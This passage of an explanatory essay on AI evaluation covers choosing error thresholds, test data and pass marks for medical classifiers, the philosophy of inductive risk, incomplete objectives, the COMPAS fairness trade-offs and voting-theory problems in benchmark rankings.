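B's precision is eight times as high in the referral clinic as in the general public, although the system is the same. A doctor who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms should choose B for the clinic and A for the general public.

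Probabilities go wrong in the same way. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that developers of medical systems often deliberately train them on data with a more even mix of sick and healthy people than doctors will see. The paper describes a correction based on Bayes' rule, which works if the disease looks the same in both populations. A mole with a 10% probability of disease in the referral clinic would have only a 0.9% probability in the general population. With a threshold of 2.2%, the clinic should flag it and the public app should clear it.

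Designers also decide which groups the test data should represent. The usual method is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or age, the same in the training and test data. As characteristics are added, each combination soon has too few cases. If developers divide 20 melanomas by sex and four age bands, each combination has an average of 2.5 cases. Dividing them further by three ethnic groups reduces the average to less than one. Developers therefore often match each characteristic separately rather than in combination. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, this can hide poor performance for a group such as Black women, even if the test data contains the right proportions of Black people and of women.

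Other characteristics are easy to overlook, including the type of camera and how hard each case is to diagnose. Many datasets also contain several photographs of the same patient. Splitting the data by patient rather than by photograph better predicts how the system will do on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the characteristics of individual photographs. A developer can't represent everything equally well, so the choice of what to stratify on determines which patients the test is likely to detect errors for.

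Small numbers also make the score uncertain. B found 19 of 20 melanomas, but the standard 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 75% to almost 100%. Developers often estimate such ranges by bootstrapping. They draw many new test sets at random from the data they have and check how much the score varies, but this can't correct for people missing from the data.

### Setting the pass mark

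Skin Analytics aims for a recall of at least 95% for melanoma, so B would only just pass. If the bottom of the confidence interval had to reach 95%, B would fail badly, and so would a system that found all 20 melanomas. To pass, the developer would need a test with at least 72 melanomas and no misses. The stricter rule protects patients from a system that passed by luck. It also delays good systems, and a developer may struggle to find 72 melanomas in a small minority group.

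An obvious pass mark is the performance of people who do the same job. Dermatologists vary in accuracy, for example, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether an AI system in dermatology should match the average one or the best. They think the answer depends on what the system is for. If it replaces regular check-ups by a dermatologist, it should do better than the dermatologist. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower score may be enough, because patients would otherwise have no specialist check. People may reasonably demand more from an AI system than from a person if its decisions are harder to challenge. If nobody did the system's task before, there is no human score to use, and the designer has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

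Some projects never set a pass mark. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, followed one in Brazil for 15 months. The government's online participation platform had collected more than 60,000 proposals from citizens, and a publicly funded team built a classifier to sort them by theme. The researchers reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project documents and interviews with six people involved. The team had written down only 40% of these, and none of the 17 that were criteria for the project's success.

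The interviewees described no shared numerical threshold for accepting the classifier. One expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that the team had never defined one. An engineer said that people could not tell from the F1 score what the result meant. This is understandable, since a system with system A's precision and recall swapped would have the same F1 of 0.57.

The technical team judged the classifier by comparing its output with human classifications. Subject experts checked examples to see whether each proposal belonged to the theme it was given, and at one stage they found the results "still very far off". There was also a political assessment of whether the tool was mature enough not to damage the platform's credibility. Nobody evaluated whether the classification was useful to its intended users, and the researchers found no evidence that the classifier ever ran on the live platform.

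The team took its categories from a government vocabulary, partly because managers knew it and it had official standing. A former director at the body that requested the platform called it "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". Even a perfect F1 score would not have shown that the classifier sorted proposals in a way that the people who wrote them would recognise.

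There are reasons not to fix a pass mark at the start. People on the project often discovered what they wanted only when they saw results they disliked, and a pass mark for the first version would have applied to a method the team later abandoned. But without any agreed standard, neither the classifier's developers nor its critics could show whether it was ready. Ferreira and colleagues suggest agreeing early on how experts will review a sample, what result is acceptable and how to evaluate the tool in use.

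The study covers a single project, and its first author worked on the project team. The researchers did not interview citizens or ministry managers. The study shows how a public body can end up without a pass mark, but not how often this happens.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers have long debated whether judgments like these belong in science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they are unavoidable. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

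Rudner argued that accepting a result requires a standard of evidence, and that choosing the standard is a value judgment even when a scientist follows a convention without thinking about ethics. Accepting the claim "this app can safely discharge patients" requires such a standard too.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take this risk well before they announce a conclusion. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals and use a significance level to decide whether the difference is real. For a given experiment, a stricter level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so a harmful chemical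 is more likely to pass as safe. A clinic makes the same trade-off when it moves a threshold.

Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify ambiguous data and interpret the results. People who later use the findings may not know that scientists made these choices. Douglas therefore rejected the idea that only the users of science need to think about the consequences of mistakes.

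The argument also applies to benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction contest in which models were poor at predicting how people's lives would turn out. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to target help better. The opposite mistake may lead governments to spend money on algorithms that fail the people they should help.

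The view that science should be free of such values seems to have lost ground among philosophers since 2000, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). It still has a good defence, and machine-learning researchers use a version of it.

### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner's reasoning but not with his premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. In Jeffrey's view, they should instead report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

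His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be much more certain that it is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate monkeys. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

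Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also conceded that his account needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

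In machine learning, the equivalent proposal is to publish calibrated probabilities, or a curve of results at every threshold, and leave the threshold to the user. Good probabilities let each clinic set its own r, which the developer sets for all of them if it releases only the labels "harmless" and "suspicious".

The probabilities have to be good, however, and accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Liu and colleagues compared two models on a dataset of car ratings. A decision tree was slightly more accurate than a random forest, at 91.7% against 90.4%. But its log loss (another name for cross-entropy) was much worse, at 3.00 against 0.34, because it gave extremely high probabilities to its wrong answers. Anyone who set a threshold on the tree's probabilities would have been badly misled.

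Calibration alone is not enough either. A system that gives every mole a 0.2% probability of being a melanoma is perfectly calibrated if 0.2% of moles are melanomas, but it doesn't distinguish melanomas from other moles.

### Scores that weight the thresholds

A clinic that wants to choose its own threshold first has to choose a model, usually by comparing the models' scores. The natural candidates for scoring are proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Two examples are log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a melanoma, 0 for a healthy mole).

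These scores seem to avoid any decision about costs, but they don't. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a general way to compare forecasters by the losses that follow from acting on their probabilities. It shows that a proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the costs of errors at different thresholds. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c, so that the best threshold is c. Apart from a constant factor,

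score = ∫ w(c) × (average cost of errors at threshold c) dc, with c running from 0 to 1.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight w(c). Log loss uses the weight 1/[c(1 − c)], which is larger for thresholds near 0 and 1. Levinstein, a philosopher, explains that a person who doesn't know which decisions lie ahead can average the losses that a probability might lead to, and the result is a proper scoring rule.

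The weights that a score gives to different thresholds may not suit a particular problem. Anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm should use a threshold of 5% or less, but 95% of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds above 5%. Log loss gives over 11 times as much weight to a threshold of 2.2% as to one of 50%, which is better for melanoma but might be worse for spam.

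Flores, Schiff and colleagues show that the range of thresholds used for scoring can change which model scores best. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women with a high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines disagree about how high the risk should be. Common thresholds are 1.66%, 2% and 3%. If a cancer in an untreated woman counts as a miss, the 1.66% threshold implies that a miss is 59 times as bad as a false alarm (r = 59), and the 3% threshold implies that it is 32 times as bad (r = 32). The researchers compared four models, two of them built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They scored the models over all thresholds and then only over the disputed range.

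| Model | Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | Log loss, all thresholds (lower is better) | Log loss, 1.66% to 3% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost tuned for a 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

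A different model scores best in each column. Some of the gaps are tiny, but the tuned model is clearly the worst over all thresholds and clearly the best over the range doctors would use.

The area under the ROC curve depends only on whether a model ranks sick people above healthy ones, but it also contains an assumption about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, as the statistician David Hand showed in 2009. For a calibrated model, it averages the harm from errors over thresholds, weighting each threshold by how often the model produces that score. If one model gives many people a risk near 1%, the measure puts a lot of weight on a threshold at which a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. If another gives many people a risk near 10%, much of the weight falls on a threshold at which a miss is as bad as nine. The two models are then judged by different standards that nobody chose.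 Flores, Schiff and colleagues accept that the measure makes sense when a service has a fixed number of places but developers don't yet know how many, since the ranking is then what matters.

### How far Jeffrey's reply works

Publishing the whole curve avoids these hidden weights and sometimes settles which system to use. A system with one miss and five false alarms would be better than both A and B for almost any r, because it equals the better of the two on each kind of error. People who disagree about r could still agree to use it. In the breast cancer example, the tuned model had the lowest cost across the whole disputed range, so doctors who prefer 1.66% and doctors who prefer 3% also have reason to pick the same model, even though they would treat different women. When the curves cross inside the range people care about, as they do for A and B at an r of 44, somebody has to decide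 which part of the range matters more.

So Jeffrey was right that developers should not decide for everyone how bad each kind of error is when they can report probabilities instead. Users can then apply their own values. To compare models, they need to agree only on a plausible range of thresholds, which is much easier than agreeing on one value of r.

Douglas's point about earlier choices is harder to answer. A clinic that receives a probability of 3% can choose what to do with it, but it can't undo the developer's decision to trust one dermatologist's labels or to test on few patients with dark skin. Even the claim that a model is well calibrated involves a choice. Flores, Smith and colleagues point out that probabilities need to be reliable only around the thresholds people will use, so whoever checks calibration has to decide which thresholds those are.

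Users also can't always handle probabilities themselves. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form their results have to take. An app that tells patients whether a mole is "suspicious" raises the same problem, since somebody decided at what probability that word applies.

Patients who share a service cannot each have a personal threshold. In a clinic with 50 appointments, a worried patient who wants to be checked at a 1% risk may take the place of somebody whose risk is 5%. The clinic needs one rule for all its patients, including those who would weigh the errors differently.

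## Whether one designer can stand in for everyone affected

One person or team usually picks the clinic's threshold, along with the labels, the metric, the test data and the pass mark. This designer can fail the people affected by leaving out something they care about, or because no system can meet all their demands at the same time. Learning more about these people can correct an omission, but it can't remove a real conflict between their demands.

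### Leaving something out

An objective can go wrong even if everything in it is desirable. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that would never turn at a busy junction because its designers define safe driving as always giving way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when omissions do serious harm. Their mathematical model has one person, who cares about L attributes of the world, and one AI system, whose objective contains only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The main assumptions are:

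- The person's utility, meaning how good the world is for them overall, rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The objective rewards more of each attribute it contains and ignores the rest.
- The system keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as it can go.
- Each attribute has a minimum.

If this process settles, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

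Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation service whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

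| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective is a good guide to utility at first, because revenue and engagement start so low. After the midpoint, the objective keeps rising while utility falls, and the community ends up worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

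The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The paper's main theorem shows when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, it requires that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses and a few technical assumptions are met. The theorem then applies to every incomplete objective, however carefully the designer chooses what to include.

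### Repairing an incomplete objective

One remedy is to make the system keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. In the example, this prevents the loss but also prevents any improvement, because diversity and well-being already use nearly all the resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

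Another remedy is for the designer to check the state of the world at fixed intervals and then keep the objective, change it or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing if the system may destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. But if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the checks, the designer can secure steady improvement by rewarding the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, the designer should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop.

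Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model. At each check, the designer rewards the attribute that adds the most per unit of resources and the one that adds the least, and holds the others constant. The service would trade diversity for revenue until both reached 5, and then do the same with well-being and engagement.

All these remedies require the designer to know what the omitted attributes are, and updating the objective also requires knowing how much each one matters. It is reasonable to assume that people know this about their own wishes, but much bolder to assume that a designer knows it about the wishes of thousands of strangers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes only one person, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares incomplete objectives to contracts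 that can't cover every eventuality, also lists this as an unsolved problem.

To conclude from the theorem that designers leave out what matters to people they don't know, we must also assume that designers notice their own concerns more readily than other people's. That assumption is plausible, but designers leave things out for other reasons too. CarCorp's team dropped its preferred target because it lacked the data, and asking borrowers what they wanted would not have provided that data.

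The model also concerns optimisation, in which developers adjust their systems again and again to raise the same score. A hospital that uses a metric once, to choose between two finished apps, may buy the wrong one, but its choice doesn't make either app worse on whatever the metric omits. Even repeated optimisation need not worsen the omitted attributes if there are resources to spare. A better camera, for instance, might make a skin app more accurate for every group of patients.

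### The COMPAS dispute

Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. One such program, COMPAS, made by Northpointe, gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of who was arrested again within two years. They concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was equally predictive for Black and White defendants.

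Both could cite the same data. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
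| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica emphasised error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe emphasised precision, the share of higher-risk labels that turned out right, which was similar for both groups.

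Both measures start with the same 805 people but divide by different totals. Those people are 45% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again and 37% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk. The figures for White defendants are 23% and 41%, so on the second measure the label was wrong slightly more often for White defendants. The two measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's own reply to Northpointe gives 45%, rather than 37%, as the share of "black, higher risk defendants" whom the program misclassified.

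Different people need different metrics. A judge who sees a label wants to know how often such labels are right. The judge can't use a false positive rate directly, because nobody knows at the hearing who will be arrested again. A defendant who won't commit another crime wants to know how likely the program is to label someone like them higher risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the same system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

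The defendants' metric can translate directly into punishment. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a simple rule under which everyone labelled high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If the maximum sentence is a year longer than the minimum, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not be arrested again serve about two and a half months more on average than comparable White defendants. Criminal history explains only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she accounted for age, sex, earlier offences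 and the seriousness of the charge.

### Why the program could not satisfy both sides

Northpointe could not simply have kept its precision equal and equalised both error rates as well. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova shows that these four numbers always obey

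FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, the program correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of false flags for each correct one, gives the number of false positives. Dividing the result by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose that a program has a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people.

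| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

The program has the same precision for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people in the first group who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. When base rates differ and precision is equal, the groups must differ in the share of reoffenders missed, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, or both.

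Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem for systems that output probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y that of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y). If this is true for two different values of p, both sides must be zero, so y is 0 and x is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only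 if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Replacing the software with human judges would not help, because the theorem covers any method of assigning scores.

A designer therefore has to give up either equal precision or equal error rates, and Chouldechova describes both options. If COMPAS had kept precision equal and given Black defendants the same false positive rate as White defendants, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, rather than the 28% it did miss. In at least some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let precision differ and equalise the error rates, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. But defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

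*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica misapplied the two-year cut-off, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The precision figures above are therefore probably too high. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main complaint.

A more basic problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the gap in base rates reflects policing. Better labels might then reduce the conflict, but they would remove it only if the true rates were equal.

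A single judge who wanted both equal precision and equal error rates from COMPAS could not have had both. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on combining many people's preferences, the subject of well-known theorems by the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi. When several groups are affected, the designer's choice also determines who is worse off.

### Whether designers share the public's priorities

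A designer who wanted what most people want would at least resolve such conflicts the way the majority would. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compared the priorities of 516 people from a representative sample of the US public with those of 140 AI practitioners, after excluding inattentive respondents. Respondents chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. When asked about specific systems, they also rated most values as less important than the public did.

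The groups agreed on many trade-offs, however. Majorities of both put privacy above performance, and safety above transparency. The public split almost evenly between performance and fairness. Practitioners leaned more towards fairness, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the scenario and respondents' backgrounds. Moving the question from a bank to a medical clinic shifted answers towards performance about four times as far as being a practitioner shifted them towards fairness. A designer who knows the setting well may therefore predict the majority's view better than one who merely resembles the public.

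The practitioners were volunteers, mostly recruited through Twitter, so they may not be typical. The survey also could not show how people reasoned about the trade-offs, as the follow-up interview study *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out.

Newer surveys find larger gaps on other questions. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses surveys from 2024 to compare US adults with people who had presented or published work at AI conferences.

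| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Experts worry about errors and bias roughly as much as everyone else does, and differ mostly in what they expect to gain. This could affect where they set a pass mark, since someone who expects to benefit from a system has more reason to accept its mistakes. That is an inference, because Pew didn't ask about pass marks.

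Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar gap on a question that affects developers' own work. They asked 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Most of both groups were against it (64% of practitioners and 90% of the public), but 31% of practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since faster development can advance their careers. The respondents were not a random sample, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap.

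Views also differ on whether some systems should exist at all. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that the public leaned slightly towards agreeing that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, while AI researchers on average disagreed.

None of these surveys asked how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, or which error rates should be equal. The surveys give some reason to doubt that designers can rely on their own priorities, especially when the designers stand to gain from a system, but they don't show that designers choose worse metrics.

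### When a single designer is enough

If everyone affected wants the same thing, one designer can choose for all of them. The same is true if they disagree about how bad different errors are but one model is best across the whole range of their views, as in the breast cancer example. The case for a single designer weakens when the errors affect different people.

Expertise is a better reason to let specialists work out the options than to let them make the choice. Shen and colleagues point out that someone has to turn a general goal into precise mathematical terms. Without a specialist, a committee might well demand that a program like COMPAS have equal precision and equal error rates across groups, and never learn that it can't have both. But the mathematics doesn't determine which demand to drop. Expert estimates of the harm from each kind of error don't settle it either, since the ones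 Chouldechova cites put a missed reoffender at anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

A single designer can also keep the parts of an objective consistent. A group might choose labels that serve one purpose and a threshold that serves another, or it might never agree on a pass mark, as happened in the Brazilian project. Consistency is useful when the aim is right, but it helped to hide the bias in the American health algorithm, whose objective was built consistently around cost.

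Finally, people can hold a single designer responsible, whereas at CarCorp it would be hard to say who should answer for the 500 cut-off. But responsibility protects people only if they can see the choice and have some power to get it changed. ProPublica had to file a public records request and match scores to court records before anyone could compare the error rates in Broward County. Northpointe sold to courts, so it had a commercial reason to favour the metric that judges find useful, and defendants could not choose a different tool.

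### Diversifying the team or consulting the public

*Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, discusses bringing in more points of view by making the people who develop AI more representative and by involving those whom a system affects.

A more diverse team should notice more omissions, and its members may well have different priorities. According to Pew, 53% of male experts are more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30% of female experts. But Jakesch and colleagues estimate that the shortage of women and Black people among the practitioners they surveyed explains only about 15% of that group's lower ratings. Politics explains more of the difference over fairness, about 27%, since 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public.

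Together, the scenario and respondents' group, background and politics explained at most 15% of the variation in how important people thought a value was, and at most 8% in how they resolved a trade-off. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance. So a Black engineer wouldn't necessarily know what a Black defendant in Broward County would choose, and a team that matches the population's demographics could still misjudge what people want.

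Asking the people affected is more direct, and it works well when the problem is an oversight. Mihalcea and colleagues mention the American health insurance website HealthCare.gov, which launched in 2013 with confusing navigation and unexplained insurance terms. Trials with a varied group of applicants could have revealed these problems, and nobody would have objected to fixing them. Consultation also has to continue after launch. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer can update the objective only by seeing which omitted attributes are falling, and the first people to notice may be those who are worse off as a result.

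Consultation doesn't settle conflicts by itself. Mihalcea and colleagues recommend involving caseworkers, foster families and foster children in the design of child welfare software, but these groups may well disagree about which errors are worse. Mihalcea and colleagues also warn that designing a system with a particular community can conflict with the wish to use one system everywhere. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues accept in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) that some criteria are mutually exclusive. They propose giving each group information in a form it can use and having the groups negotiate. This goes further than a survey, but somebody still has to decide what happens if the negotiation fails. Some researchers have gone further still and let affected people write the criteria themselves.

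Jakesch and colleagues argue that majority agreement alone may not justify a requirement in a particular setting, and that opinion research can't replace ethical reasoning. They suggest that guidelines could instead ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against widely held priorities.

A duty to consult the people affected would be modest but useful for a company like Northpointe. If it had consulted defendants, it would probably have learned that false positive rates mattered to them. It would still have had to choose between their metric and the one that suited the judges, and the judges, unlike the defendants, were its customers.

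## Combining several metrics into one ranking

Northpointe could favour either the defendants' metric or the judges', but a designer who wants both to count needs a rule for combining them. So does anyone who ranks language models on more than one test. Some researchers now study these rules as voting systems, in which the models are candidates and each metric or task is a voter that ranks them from best to worst. Benchmark designers can then draw on more than two centuries of work on elections, including proofs that no voting rule can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

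### A ranking that goes in a circle

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the analogy to HELM, a Stanford project that runs many language models on the same tests and records several metrics for each. The paper uses HELM's results for 23 older models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Three of the models performed as follows in formal logic.

| | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Output length in bytes (lower is better) |
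|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The simplest rule is majority comparison, which ranks one model above another if it is better on more of the metrics. This rule can rank models in a circle. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so none of the three ranks first. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

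Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That count overstates how common cycles are, because the researchers searched every trio of models and all 20 ways of picking three metrics from six, and counted a subject if they found a single cycle. In a separate test with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, but most of those sets were small. With nine models, the figure was 80% for three metrics and 58% for four.

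### Arrow's theorem

A different rule can avoid cycles, but only by having some other fault. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this around 1950 for rules that use only rankings and ignore the size of the gaps between candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, which read as follows when metrics are the voters:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
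- Social ordering: the result is a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: a model that is better than another on every metric ranks above it overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single metric settles the order of every pair of models, whatever the other metrics show.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each metric, and not on any third model.

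If there are at least three models and two metrics, no rule can meet all five conditions. Majority comparison violates social ordering, and ranking by accuracy alone violates non-dictatorship.

Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats the others. When there are no ties, this gives the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking. Both rules break independence, meaning that adding or removing one model can change the order of two others. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example in which nine tasks are the voters.

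| Tasks | Models, best first | After model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 are tied with ten wins each. Adding model 4 breaks the tie, because it loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, although neither model's performance has changed and model 1 is still better than model 2 on six of the nine tasks.

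Adding a model can also reverse the order of existing ones in real results. Gordienko and colleagues averaged the ranks of the 15 most accurate models in high school world history on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped a place on time, and GPT-3.5 overtook it in the overall ranking. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

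Independence is the most disputed of the five conditions. The political scientist Gerry Mackie points out that it makes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the choice between Bush and Gore in 2000, although Nader was on the ballot. Opinions of other candidates can be useful evidence, since a voter who ranks several candidates between two others probably sees a large gap between those two. This argument against independence is weaker for benchmarks, where the scores show the size of the gap directly.

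### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that the five conditions conflict, but not which one to give up. It therefore doesn't justify leaving the choice to a single designer, even though a rule that always follows one person meets the other four conditions. A single designer who cares about several things also faces the same problem. Someone who values accuracy, speed and brevity equally, and prefers whichever model does better on most of them, would get the same cycle on formal logic. In 1954, Kenneth May used Arrow's framework to explain why one person's preferences are often cyclical in experiments.

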